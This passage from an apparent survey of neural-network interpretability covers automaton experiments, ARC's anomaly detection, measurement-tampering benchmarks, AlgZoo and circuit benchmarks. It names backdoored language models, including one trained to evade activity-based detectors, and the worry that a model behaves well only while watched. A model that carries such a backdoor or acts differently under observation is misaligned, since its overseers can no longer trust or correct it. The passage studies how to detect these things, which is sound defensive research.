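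Good predictions don't show how a network makes them, so Kazemian and colleagues also measured where attention went on 20,000 test runs. In both designs and all three kinds of automaton, a substantial share went to the cells that the theory picks out. One of Guo and Liu's experiments suggests that this measure shouldn't be relied on alone. Three networks of one design completed almost every rollout, but the token with the most attention was at the matching case 99.9 per cent of the time in two of them and only 32 per cent in the third. Earlier layers can move information to other tokens, so a network may use the right evidence even when its attention seems to be on something else.

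Kazemian and colleagues then set the attention on the predicted cells to zero and scaled up the rest. Accuracy fell, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen cells had little effect. In the first layer this is weak support for the theory, because the next state depends on the neighbourhood and any successful network has to use it somehow. The second-layer result is more informative, because a network that identified the whole rule from other neighbourhoods should remain fairly accurate without the matching cases, and these networks did not.

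The third method was the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from the activity at one stage of the network. According to the theory, the neighbourhood should become readable straight after first-layer attention in the separate-heads design, but only after the feed-forward network in the single-head design. In both, the network's prediction should become readable after second-layer attention. The probe results matched these expectations in all three kinds of automaton. This is a sharper test than the attention measurements because a vaguer theory would not have predicted the difference between the two designs.

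A probe can find information that the network never uses, like the needless distinctions in Gilpin's networks. A more direct test would be to change the neighbourhood values gathered inside the network, for instance from 011 to 010, and check whether the prediction changes to the one for 010.

The trained networks also differed from the hand-built circuit. Some of their attention went to cells outside the predicted sets. The exact construction turns 6/9 into 7/11 by adding a token that represents the prior assumption, but the trained networks' input contained only cells and separators. They must have approximated that correction by other means, perhaps with the feed-forward network that follows second-layer attention, which the construction doesn't need. The trained networks also had 128 numbers per token, more than the 20 that the hand-built separate-heads circuit needs for elementary automata.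 The evidence supports gathering and matching as a large part of what these networks do, but it doesn't show what else they compute.

### A row that the network never saw

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, got around Gilpin's point about missing rows by training networks to predict several steps. Gray used rule 150 (left XOR centre XOR right) and excluded one of the eight neighbourhoods from the training score wherever it occurred. A network that predicts one step gets no information about the missing output. Over two steps, a wrong value for that output becomes part of other neighbourhoods, where training penalises the errors it causes. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that one step of data never determines the missing output and that two steps always do.

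Rule 150 is a hard case because flipping any one cell in a neighbourhood flips the output. A method that copies the answer from the most similar neighbourhoods therefore always gets the missing row wrong. A network that does this has learned a different automaton. For example, if the missing row is 111, the network fills it with 0 and computes rule 22, although it is right on the other seven rows.

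Most networks did fail at first. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing row. Gray trained longer on neighbourhoods that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs then succeeded. The way the network passed its predictions from step to step also mattered. Gray tested this on a rule that reads five cells, with 8 of its 32 neighbourhoods withheld:

| Training method | Successful runs |
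|---|---|
| Several steps, passing on probabilities | 10 of 10 |
| Several steps, rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 | 1 of 10 |
| One step | 0 of 10 |

Gray then examined the two-layer transformers that had succeeded on rule 150. The logit lens, which applies the network's final readout to earlier stages, recovered the XOR at most 3 per cent of the time after the first layer and 100 per cent of the time after the second. Probes partly recovered the neighbours' states after the first layer, but recovered the XOR only after the second. This resembles Kazemian and colleagues' networks, in which the first layer collects the cells that the second layer uses.

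Gray also fitted a polynomial in the three cells to the outputs of two successful networks and found large terms that multiply cells together, as XOR requires. The polynomial has eight coefficients, as many as the table has rows, so it can fit any elementary rule without error. The fit therefore confirms only which outputs the networks give, not the steps they take. Gray claims only that the networks compute XOR, and notes that several different circuits could do so.

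### Attention that forms suddenly

An inspector's findings may also depend on when training stopped. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained four-layer transformers on a mix of runs from 256 rules for one-dimensional, four-state automata. On longer rows, the error stayed level for a long time and then dropped sharply. This plateau lasted longer as the rows got longer, and with 512 cells the networks had made no progress after 10,000 training steps.

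Raising the attention scores of the correct three-cell window in the previous row shortened the wait to about 100 steps at every length and made the 512-cell task learnable. Changing the number of rules or states did not affect the wait. Learning which cells to attend to was therefore slow, while learning what to do with them was quick.

Baherwani and colleagues' evidence about individual heads comes from other tasks. In one, each output bit was the XOR of three out of 16 input bits. The error dropped suddenly at the same time as two heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the inputs of a single output bit. They also studied Pythia, a family of language models, by comparing the saved versions from just before and just after a model acquired a skill. Copying the attention patterns of a few heads from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of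 the improvement.

Guo and Liu saw a similar split on unseen rules. Their standard transformers either began to use the evidence about the rule within 18,000 training steps or never did, even after 200,000. One network learned to use it in a shorter run but not in a longer one that started from the same random seed. Inspecting a single network could therefore mislead researchers about what its architecture usually learns.

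The experiment with raised attention scores shows that attending to the right window is enough to start learning. Networks without this help may still read the neighbourhood in another way, for example by spreading the computation over several layers, and the drop in error would look much the same in either case.

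## Applying the glider approach to neural networks

ARC calls the general version of its glider proposal mechanistic anomaly detection. The idea is to explain why a network shows some behaviour on trusted inputs, then flag any new input that leads to the same behaviour in a way the explanation doesn't cover.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC wants to find inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, even if they look perfectly normal. The parts of the glider example correspond to parts of a network as follows:

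| Game of Life | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Random starting cells | The input |
| The grid as it runs | The activity of the units, layer by layer |
| The two sensors' readings | The output, such as a prediction of what several cameras will show |
| An A-B pattern | The behaviour to explain, such as every camera showing a diamond |
| One glider crosses both sensors | The usual cause, such as a diamond that is still in its vault |
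| Two gliders happen to arrive at the right times | An unusual cause, such as a thief who has tampered with the cameras |

Checking a large network for the usual cause is harder than checking a Life grid for a glider, so researchers have tested detectors that use substitutes for a full explanation. ARC suggested trying them on networks with backdoors, which are trained to behave normally unless the input contains a secret trigger. Experimenters therefore know which mechanism was at work in each case.

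### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets that are closer to the story of the diamond. One consists of short Python programs in which a vault starts with a diamond inside. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. The robber can fool the hardness check by replacing the diamond with an equally hard rock. In a "fake positive", all three measurements indicate a diamond that isn't there.

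A language model learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to turn this model into a classifier for whether the diamond is really there. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones without true labels. Of the untrusted programs, 40 per cent are real positives and 10 per cent are fake positives. A classifier that only checked whether all three measurements were positive would classify every trusted program correctly, but couldn't distinguish real positives from fake ones.

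The link with gliders is that measurements may agree for different reasons. According to *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, one mechanism might make them agree in both trusted examples and real positives, and another in fake positives. A network that predicts the measurements might reflect this difference internally. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. However, they produce classifiers, which can succeed without explaining why the measurements agree.

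### Right answers from the wrong character

The research group EleutherAI compared detectors more directly in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). The group trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like cases on hard questions with new names.

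Some detectors used the activity of the network's units. Others used attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each attention head's activity were replaced by its average. Attribution comes closer to an explanation because it describes what each head contributed to the answer.

Johnston and colleagues scored both kinds in two ways. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the trusted average, allowing for the usual spread. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the region around a case is with the regions around its nearest neighbours. The results below are AUROC scores, the chance that a random anomalous case gets a higher score than a random normal one:

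| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activity, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Attribution helped slightly on Mistral and hurt on Llama, and combining the two kinds of information didn't improve detection. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that no attribution method consistently beat the simpler detectors.

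The averages combine tasks with very different scores. On Llama, the average score across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each arithmetic task, but between 0.42 and 0.53 for the others, where guessing would score 0.5. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found that detection worked well when the average activity for Alice-like prompts was far from that for Bob-like prompts, and that these two averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral.

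Detection worked about as well when the two characters would give the same answer as when their answers would differ. This is encouraging because the aim is to catch unusual reasons even when the output looks fine. But the detectors may have responded only to the kind of character. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name "Alice", and adding more names made detection harder on most tasks.

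### Testing whether two answers share a mechanism

A newer method does much better on backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), the detector works as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the network by nudging its weights at random, while staying close to the original.
2. Record each copy's error on a set of trusted examples and on the new input. For the new input, count the original network's answer as correct.
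3. Measure how strongly the errors rise and fall together, and flag the input if the correlation is weak.

Suppose the network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. Nudging the weights that detect wings will change its errors on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. If a backdoor trigger in a picture makes the network answer "aeroplane", the error on that picture will depend on other weights and vary separately from the errors on ordinary pictures.

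Keenan and colleagues compared this method with four detectors that use the network's activity. The table gives AUROC scores on Gemma 2B, a small language model:

| Backdoor | Best activity-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to hide from activity-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

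They also tested image classifiers, using a score on which 0.5 means that a defence achieved nothing and 1 means that it stopped the backdoor without reducing accuracy. Their method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. However, they gave each detector the threshold that maximised its score, which someone without labelled attacks couldn't do. The advantage also shrank when only 0.1 per cent of the training images contained the trigger, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59.

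The method needs more computation than activity-based detectors. It also needs a set of examples whose answers and mechanisms are both trustworthy. Keenan and colleagues call their evidence on cases other than backdoors preliminary.

Detectors that look for shared mechanisms can therefore beat simpler ones, at least on planted backdoors, but EleutherAI's results show that using attribution doesn't guarantee this. Neither group tested ARC's original proposal, which called for an argument for why the mechanism produces the answers. A correlation between errors is only a sign that two answers share a mechanism.

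### Why ARC turned to averages

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has itself mostly put anomaly detection on hold. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a staff member's account, says that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. The author can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works on estimating a network's average output over many inputs, which is a quantity that can be checked. If the output is 1 when a certain event happens and 0 otherwise, the average is the event's probability, so rare disasters are a natural application. *ARC progress update* (2025) gives an example in which a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster's probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and it would take about 10¹⁸ random samples to observe it once.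 Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each condition's probability separately from a few million runs and multiply the results.

ARC's first experiments on low-probability estimation used language models. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that white-box methods, which use a network's internals, beat naive sampling, although they weren't the best methods tested. ARC then moved to simpler networks and a stricter standard, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that for any type of network, some method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling, given the same amount of computation and a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be no longer than the list of the network's weights.

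The method must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't fully defined. Roughly, it can't rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose a function takes 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and we have no reason to expect either. We test 100 of its 1,048,576 inputs, and all give 1. A sampling estimate of the average is 1. A mechanistic estimate counts the 100 known outputs as 1 and all the others as ½, which gives 0.50005. A mechanistic estimate closer to 1 would have to be based on a reason why the untested inputs should also give 1.

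At first, an "explanation" could meet this standard just by stating the average. ARC ruled this out by requiring the same explanation to help answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC believes the conjecture because it expects a surprising average to have a cause. If assuming independence gives an estimate of 50 per cent but the true figure is 49, about 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. The gap might arise because parts of the network share inputs, in which case the explanation can include that fact. Or it might be a coincidence, with the output depending on only ten of the input bits. The explanation can then list those ten bits, and the method can check all 1,024 combinations.

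### Beating sampling on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has met its standard for one kind of network, wide multilayer perceptrons with random, untrained weights. In a multilayer perceptron, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) uses a refined version of cumulant propagation, ARC's earlier method for circuits.

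For *n* units per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², because each run takes about *n*² operations and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. ARC's method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² at a fixed depth and for sufficiently small errors. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

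It did even better on rare events. Using as much arithmetic as *N* samples require, it sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100*N*) to within 30 per cent. A set of *N* samples would contain no such event 99 times out of 100.

These savings are in arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve it, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says the existing methods break down with depth.

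Training is the larger obstacle. The method first treats activity as roughly Gaussian, then tracks the simplest departures from that. In a trained network, a few complicated correlations can matter much more than these simple ones, just as one glider mattered more than the average density of a Life grid. The estimator would need a way to identify which correlations to track.

### The smallest AlgZoo network

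Trained networks remain hard to explain even when they are tiny. *AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest of these has ten parameters and reads two numbers, *x* and then *y*, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, with every weight set to 1 or −1:

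```
after x:   p = ReLU(x)            q = ReLU(−x)
after y:   u = ReLU(y − p + q)    v = ReLU(p − q − y)
scores:    first position  u − v
           second position v − u
```

Since *p* − *q* is always *x*, the second line simplifies to *u* = ReLU(*y* − *x*) and *v* = ReLU(*x* − *y*). For *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, *u* is 2 and *v* is 0, so the first position has the higher score, 2 against −2.

The trained network has the same signs but less tidy weights. After a rescaling that doesn't affect its answers, its units for positive *x* are

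```
u = ReLU(y − ax)    v = ReLU(cx − y)    with a at most 1 and c at least 1
```

If *y* is above *cx*, only *u* is active and the network correctly picks the first number. If *y* is below *ax*, only *v* is active and it correctly picks the second. The network can make mistakes only between these limits, in a wedge around the line *y* = *x*, where it compares a multiple of *x* with a multiple of *y*. The two multipliers differ by only about one part in 2,048. Negative *x* gives a second, similar wedge.

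We can estimate the error rate without running the network. The test inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, so the point (*x*, *y*) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Within each wedge, the network's dividing line is about 1/4,096 of a radian from the correct one. The two slivers between these lines together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, so the network should fail about once in 13,000 attempts. This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

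### Counting surprises

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether such an analysis amounts to full understanding. The total surprise is the surprise of the facts in the explanation plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. Each fact that had an even chance of being false adds one bit. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to its weights.

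| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which multiplier is larger in each of the four regions outside the wedges | 4 |
| That the multipliers match to one part in 2,048 in both wedges | 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

Almost nothing remains to explain after these checks. The third row seems to repeat the second, because the ratio of the multipliers in each outer region is one of the four weights. Leaving out the third row would reduce the total to 36. ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, but it didn't measure that selection, so the verdict is less exact than the table makes it look.

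Checking one region at a time soon becomes impractical because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC considers this the largest network that it more or less fully understands.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what five of the network's 16 hidden units do. Two of them together track the largest number so far, and others track the largest with one recent number left out. Extending this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to those in its own design, or use what it had learned to estimate the trained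 network's accuracy.

### Has anyone explained the larger network since?

In a comment on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), one reader claims, in a summary written by an AI model, that the network makes mistakes only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close to separate. The summary gives an accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure.

This perfect match is a reason for doubt, because a sampled accuracy near 95 per cent would need roughly 180 billion runs to be reliable to six decimal places. If the calculation used the same inputs as the sampling, the match would be automatic, and the result would describe sampled errors instead of estimating accuracy mechanistically. The summary doesn't include the comparison between accuracy and compute that ARC's challenge requires, and the code is private. Christiano, who had returned to lead ARC, wrote in the same discussion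 that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone".

### Criticisms and ARC's replies

A former ARC researcher argued in 2025 that some behaviour has no explanation inside a network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the reasons for that lie in American politics. But if ARC accepts such facts without explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked", and could then miss a model that behaves well only while people are checking.

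The same critic worried about wasted effort. Suppose a model encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A search for better explanations might run out of time rediscovering gravity, which the model never used, before it reached anything dangerous.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's answers had become much clearer. ARC now expects to explain everything about a network's computation and to accept unexplained facts only about the data, preferring the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is one such simple fact. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should not adopt it as a basic fact.

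He also said that ARC no longer needs to decide which details to explain. A single explanation, about as large as the network, should help with typical questions. The estimator can handle unstructured details by computing for longer.

These replies make the programme easier to test, but they describe aims more than results. ARC hasn't tested the proposed separation between facts about data and facts about computation. ARC's staff also admit in their account that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and passing it to an estimator.

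Another critic questioned whether reasoning about independence is the right foundation for understanding networks, and compared ARC's ambitions to Wolfram's attempt to base physics on cellular automata. ARC replied that it had probably focused too narrowly on one kind of explanation, but defended looking for a mathematical account rather than human-readable stories.

Cryptography raises a different difficulty. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would. No practical analysis of the finished weights could explain a network scrambled this way, so ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms.

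Christiano describes the programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50 per cent likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

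## Tests on other systems whose workings are known

Nobody has fully explained AlgZoo's 432-parameter network, which only has to find the second-largest of ten numbers. This could be a bad sign for explaining language models, but people disagree about how far results on small, fully known systems carry over to large ones.

In one online exchange, a commenter asked what an interpretability tool for the Game of Life would look like, since single updates are trivial to explain but long runs are very hard to predict. Another commenter objected that Life is a poor stand-in for a trained network. They argued that some computations probably have no short explanation, such as SHA-256, a function that scrambles data into a fixed-length code. But the physical world is full of things like trees and cars, which recur in many places and behave alike despite differences in detail. A network trained on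 data from the world can inherit that structure, whereas Life has no such connection to the world. Others replied that Life isn't like SHA-256 either, because the same stable patterns keep appearing in its runs. An algorithm called Hashlife simulates Life much faster by reusing work on repeated patterns.

If some computations have no short explanation, a language model may contain such computations, and a method that fails on an automaton may fail on the model for the same reason. If networks can instead be explained because their training data are structured, a method could fail on automata and still work on language models. In that case, networks trained on real data should also be easier to understand than networks trained on random data.

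### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Neuroscientists also lack a known answer to check their methods against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied those methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

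| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped one or two | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed tuned to brightness | The tuned transistors examined had no direct role in brightness |
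| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another | The registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't influence the registers | Influence runs both ways |
| Reduce all the activity to six components | Some components matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

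The methods didn't lead to the textbook account, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders help carry out instructions. Jonas and Kording didn't score the methods numerically, so their conclusion that the methods failed is a judgement, though an easy one to accept.

Jonas and Kording argue that methods which can't cope with a simple processor are unlikely to work on a brain. The chip should be easier to study because it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and allows any experiment. But they also warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains, and their tests made the chip harder to study than necessary, because starting up a game uses many functions at once. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been running a program that repeated a single arithmetic operation.

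Their results also support a second argument, which doesn't depend on the chip being easier to understand than a brain. It would be wrong to call a transistor the Donkey Kong transistor just because removing it stops only that game. This counterexample shows that inferring function from damage can go wrong, so the same inference is unsafe in a brain unless something else supports it, however different the two systems are.

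### Transformers with planted circuits

In research on neural networks, a circuit is a small part of a network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers with known circuits, most of them as follows:

1. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The result follows the program exactly, but most of its weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network.
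2. The researchers assign each step of the program to a part of a new transformer.
3. During training, they run the new transformer on one input but give one of these parts the activity it would have on a second input. The output must change as the program's output would if the corresponding variable had changed.
4. They do the same with parts outside the circuit, and penalise any change in the output.

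Without the fourth step, parts outside the intended circuit also affected the output.

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. One of the best was ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them and discards those that have little effect. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep, although an earlier comparison on circuits worked out by hand found little difference between the two methods. Part of ACDC's advantage may come from how the networks were trained. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks were perfect, and this would handicap methods that rely on gradients.

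The planted answers are also open to doubt. When Gupta and colleagues set the activity of parts outside the circuit to zero, the output sometimes changed. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider this kind of intervention unreliable.

With enough planted circuits, researchers can train a network to find new ones. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) added eight transformers to the collection and trained a circuit finder on 25 cases in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. On 16 other cases, the finder's median AUROC for distinguishing a circuit's connections from other connections was 0.946. But a finder trained this way may partly learn the side effects of planting. The researchers limit their conclusions to planted circuits and know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

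### Do rankings carry over to pretrained models?

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a "worst-case analysis". They argue that a method that can't find the right circuits in these small networks won't give faithful results in the largest language models. The best test would be to rank the same methods on planted and pretrained models and compare the rankings. No one appears to have published a study designed to do this, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still lists transfer from synthetic benchmarks as an open concern.

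The closest evidence comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, who tested ten methods on one planted model and several pretrained ones. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". On the planted model, the score is AUROC. The pretrained models have no known circuit, so the score is the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, where 0 is best. These are some of the results:

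| Method | Planted model (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, which measures the effect of replacing each connection's signal | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, which estimates that effect from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with signals replaced by their averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
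| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes, which compare one part's output with another's input | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues don't report how well the rankings agree, but we can calculate it from their scores for all ten methods. The rank correlation is 0.65 between the planted model and Qwen-2.5, −0.03 between the planted model and GPT-2, and only 0.47 between the two pretrained models. These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten methods and a single planted model.

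Exact patching fits the argument from failure least well, because it was the worst method on the planted model, behind even random scores, and the best on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done badly because it is slow and so was run on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, so it can miss what happens when several change together.

The scores on pretrained models can also mislead. They measure faithfulness, meaning how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour when researchers replace the signals from everything outside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits gets the higher score. They altered known circuits by swapping some parts for others, then counted how often the circuit that matched fewer of the full model's answers on new prompts scored higher. This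 happened for about 2 per cent of pairs in the median InterpBench task and about 6 per cent in the median task on pretrained models when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and for about 25 and 27 per cent when the replacements were zeros.

In pairs of circuits that four automatic methods found in pretrained models, the worse circuit scored higher 13 to 24 per cent of the time, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts. This happens partly because the replacements change the circuit's own inputs. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the order of the scores reversed in 96. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that the choice of replacement can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

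A method's failure on a known system is evidence against using it elsewhere only if the known system is easier in the ways that matter to that method. Smaller systems aren't always easier in those ways. Planted transformers, for example, have unusually small gradients, and the redundancy in Lei and colleagues' automaton images handicapped methods that make small changes. Before generalising from a failure, a researcher needs to find its cause and check whether the larger system shares it.

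Success on an easy system shows that a method can work, but it is weak evidence that the method will work on a larger network. The larger network may perform many tasks at once and lack the features that helped the method.

### When success is misleading

A method can appear to succeed on a known system without having found anything the network learned. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. The model had four states and six symbols, and its three versions differed in whether the symbols revealed the state clearly, moderately or barely. Every transformer's prediction loss was within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible.

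The method sorted the activity inside each transformer into four clusters, matched these with the hidden states, and counted how often each cluster followed another. The table gives the distance between these counts and the true probabilities, where 0 is perfect:

| How well symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
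| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the clear version, the method did well on the trained transformer, but almost as well on one with random weights. The symbols reveal the state, and even random weights preserve much of that information. Training made a clear difference only in the moderate version.

X got better evidence about what the transformers used by replacing the activity at one position with activity from another sequence, taken from either the same cluster or a different one. Activity from a different cluster changed the output more than activity from the same cluster, by 0.227 nats in the clear version, 0.072 in the moderate one and 0.002 in the hard one.

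The method may have failed in the hard version because the transformer didn't contain four separate states to find. Even an observer who knew the whole process and guessed as well as possible would name the hidden state correctly only 38 per cent of the time. A transformer can predict the symbols well from a graded estimate of the hidden state, without ever settling on one. So the four states, though they are the ground truth about the data, may not be the ground truth about the model. The same problem could arise with ARC's two sensors, which reveal very little of the Life grid behind them.

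In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences in which the concepts of voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known, and fed them to two pretrained language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They tested linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Most features seemed to respond to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. But when the researchers altered the feature most strongly linked to one concept, other concepts in the output often changed too.

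A feature that correlates with only one concept can therefore still affect several, much as transfer entropy and causal influence differed in rule 54. It is less clear that the features misrepresent the model, because the labels describe the sentences and the model itself may link sentiment with subject area. If so, altering a faithful feature should change both.

Known features can also help test some of the scores researchers use to compare autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this with a synthetic model that has 16,384 known features. Two common scores cannot be tested this way because one needs real text and the other needs a real language model.

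### Othello and the rules of a game

Othello is closer to an automaton, because a fixed rule determines the next board from the current one and the chosen move. OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, was trained on 20 million games of random legal play to predict moves. Its input is only the list of moves, not the board. Earlier researchers still found that linear probes could read the state of the board from its activity, and that editing this representation changed the moves it predicted.

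Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether its activity also reveals when a move breaks the rules. A player can break them in three ways:

- by placing a disc on an occupied square;
- by placing a disc on an empty square without trapping a line of the opponent's discs;
- by making a move that only the opponent could legally make.

OthelloGPT rarely makes illegal moves itself. The probability it gave to them rose during the game but reached only about 7 per cent. When the researchers inserted illegal moves, linear probes trained on labelled examples accurately distinguished them from legal ones.

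Cao and colleagues then built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the network's activity shifts from each move to the next, and compares the shifts just before a suspect move with those that follow. Its AUROC was 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for moves that trapped no discs and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. Applying the detector to the features of the best of eight sparse autoencoders raised the overall figure to 0.75, whereas a short program that checks the rules would score 1. The probes show that the activity contained the information needed to identify illegal moves, so the detector must have missed much of it.

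Othello also provides a test of the claim that networks trained on real data inherit useful structure. Vafa and colleagues, whose work Cao and colleagues summarise, studied a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. It sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random play performed better.

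This is the opposite of what the claim seems to predict. Much of the structure in championship games comes from familiar openings and good strategy, which help a network predict moves without tracking the board. In random legal play, the rules are almost the only regularity. Championship games are also much scarcer, so the two versions differed in more than the kind of play. Networks may still inherit structure from their data, as the claim says, but it may not be the structure the experimenter is looking for. Gilpin's random images had a similar advantage, since they left a network no shortcut around the automaton's rule.

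### One network, many explanations

The usual standards may not single out one explanation of a network, even when the network has learned its task perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

They first removed units and connections in every possible combination, and counted what remained as a perfect circuit if it still computed XOR. This gave 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they looked for ways to label every unit as a logic gate consistent with its activity, and found about 536 on average and 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

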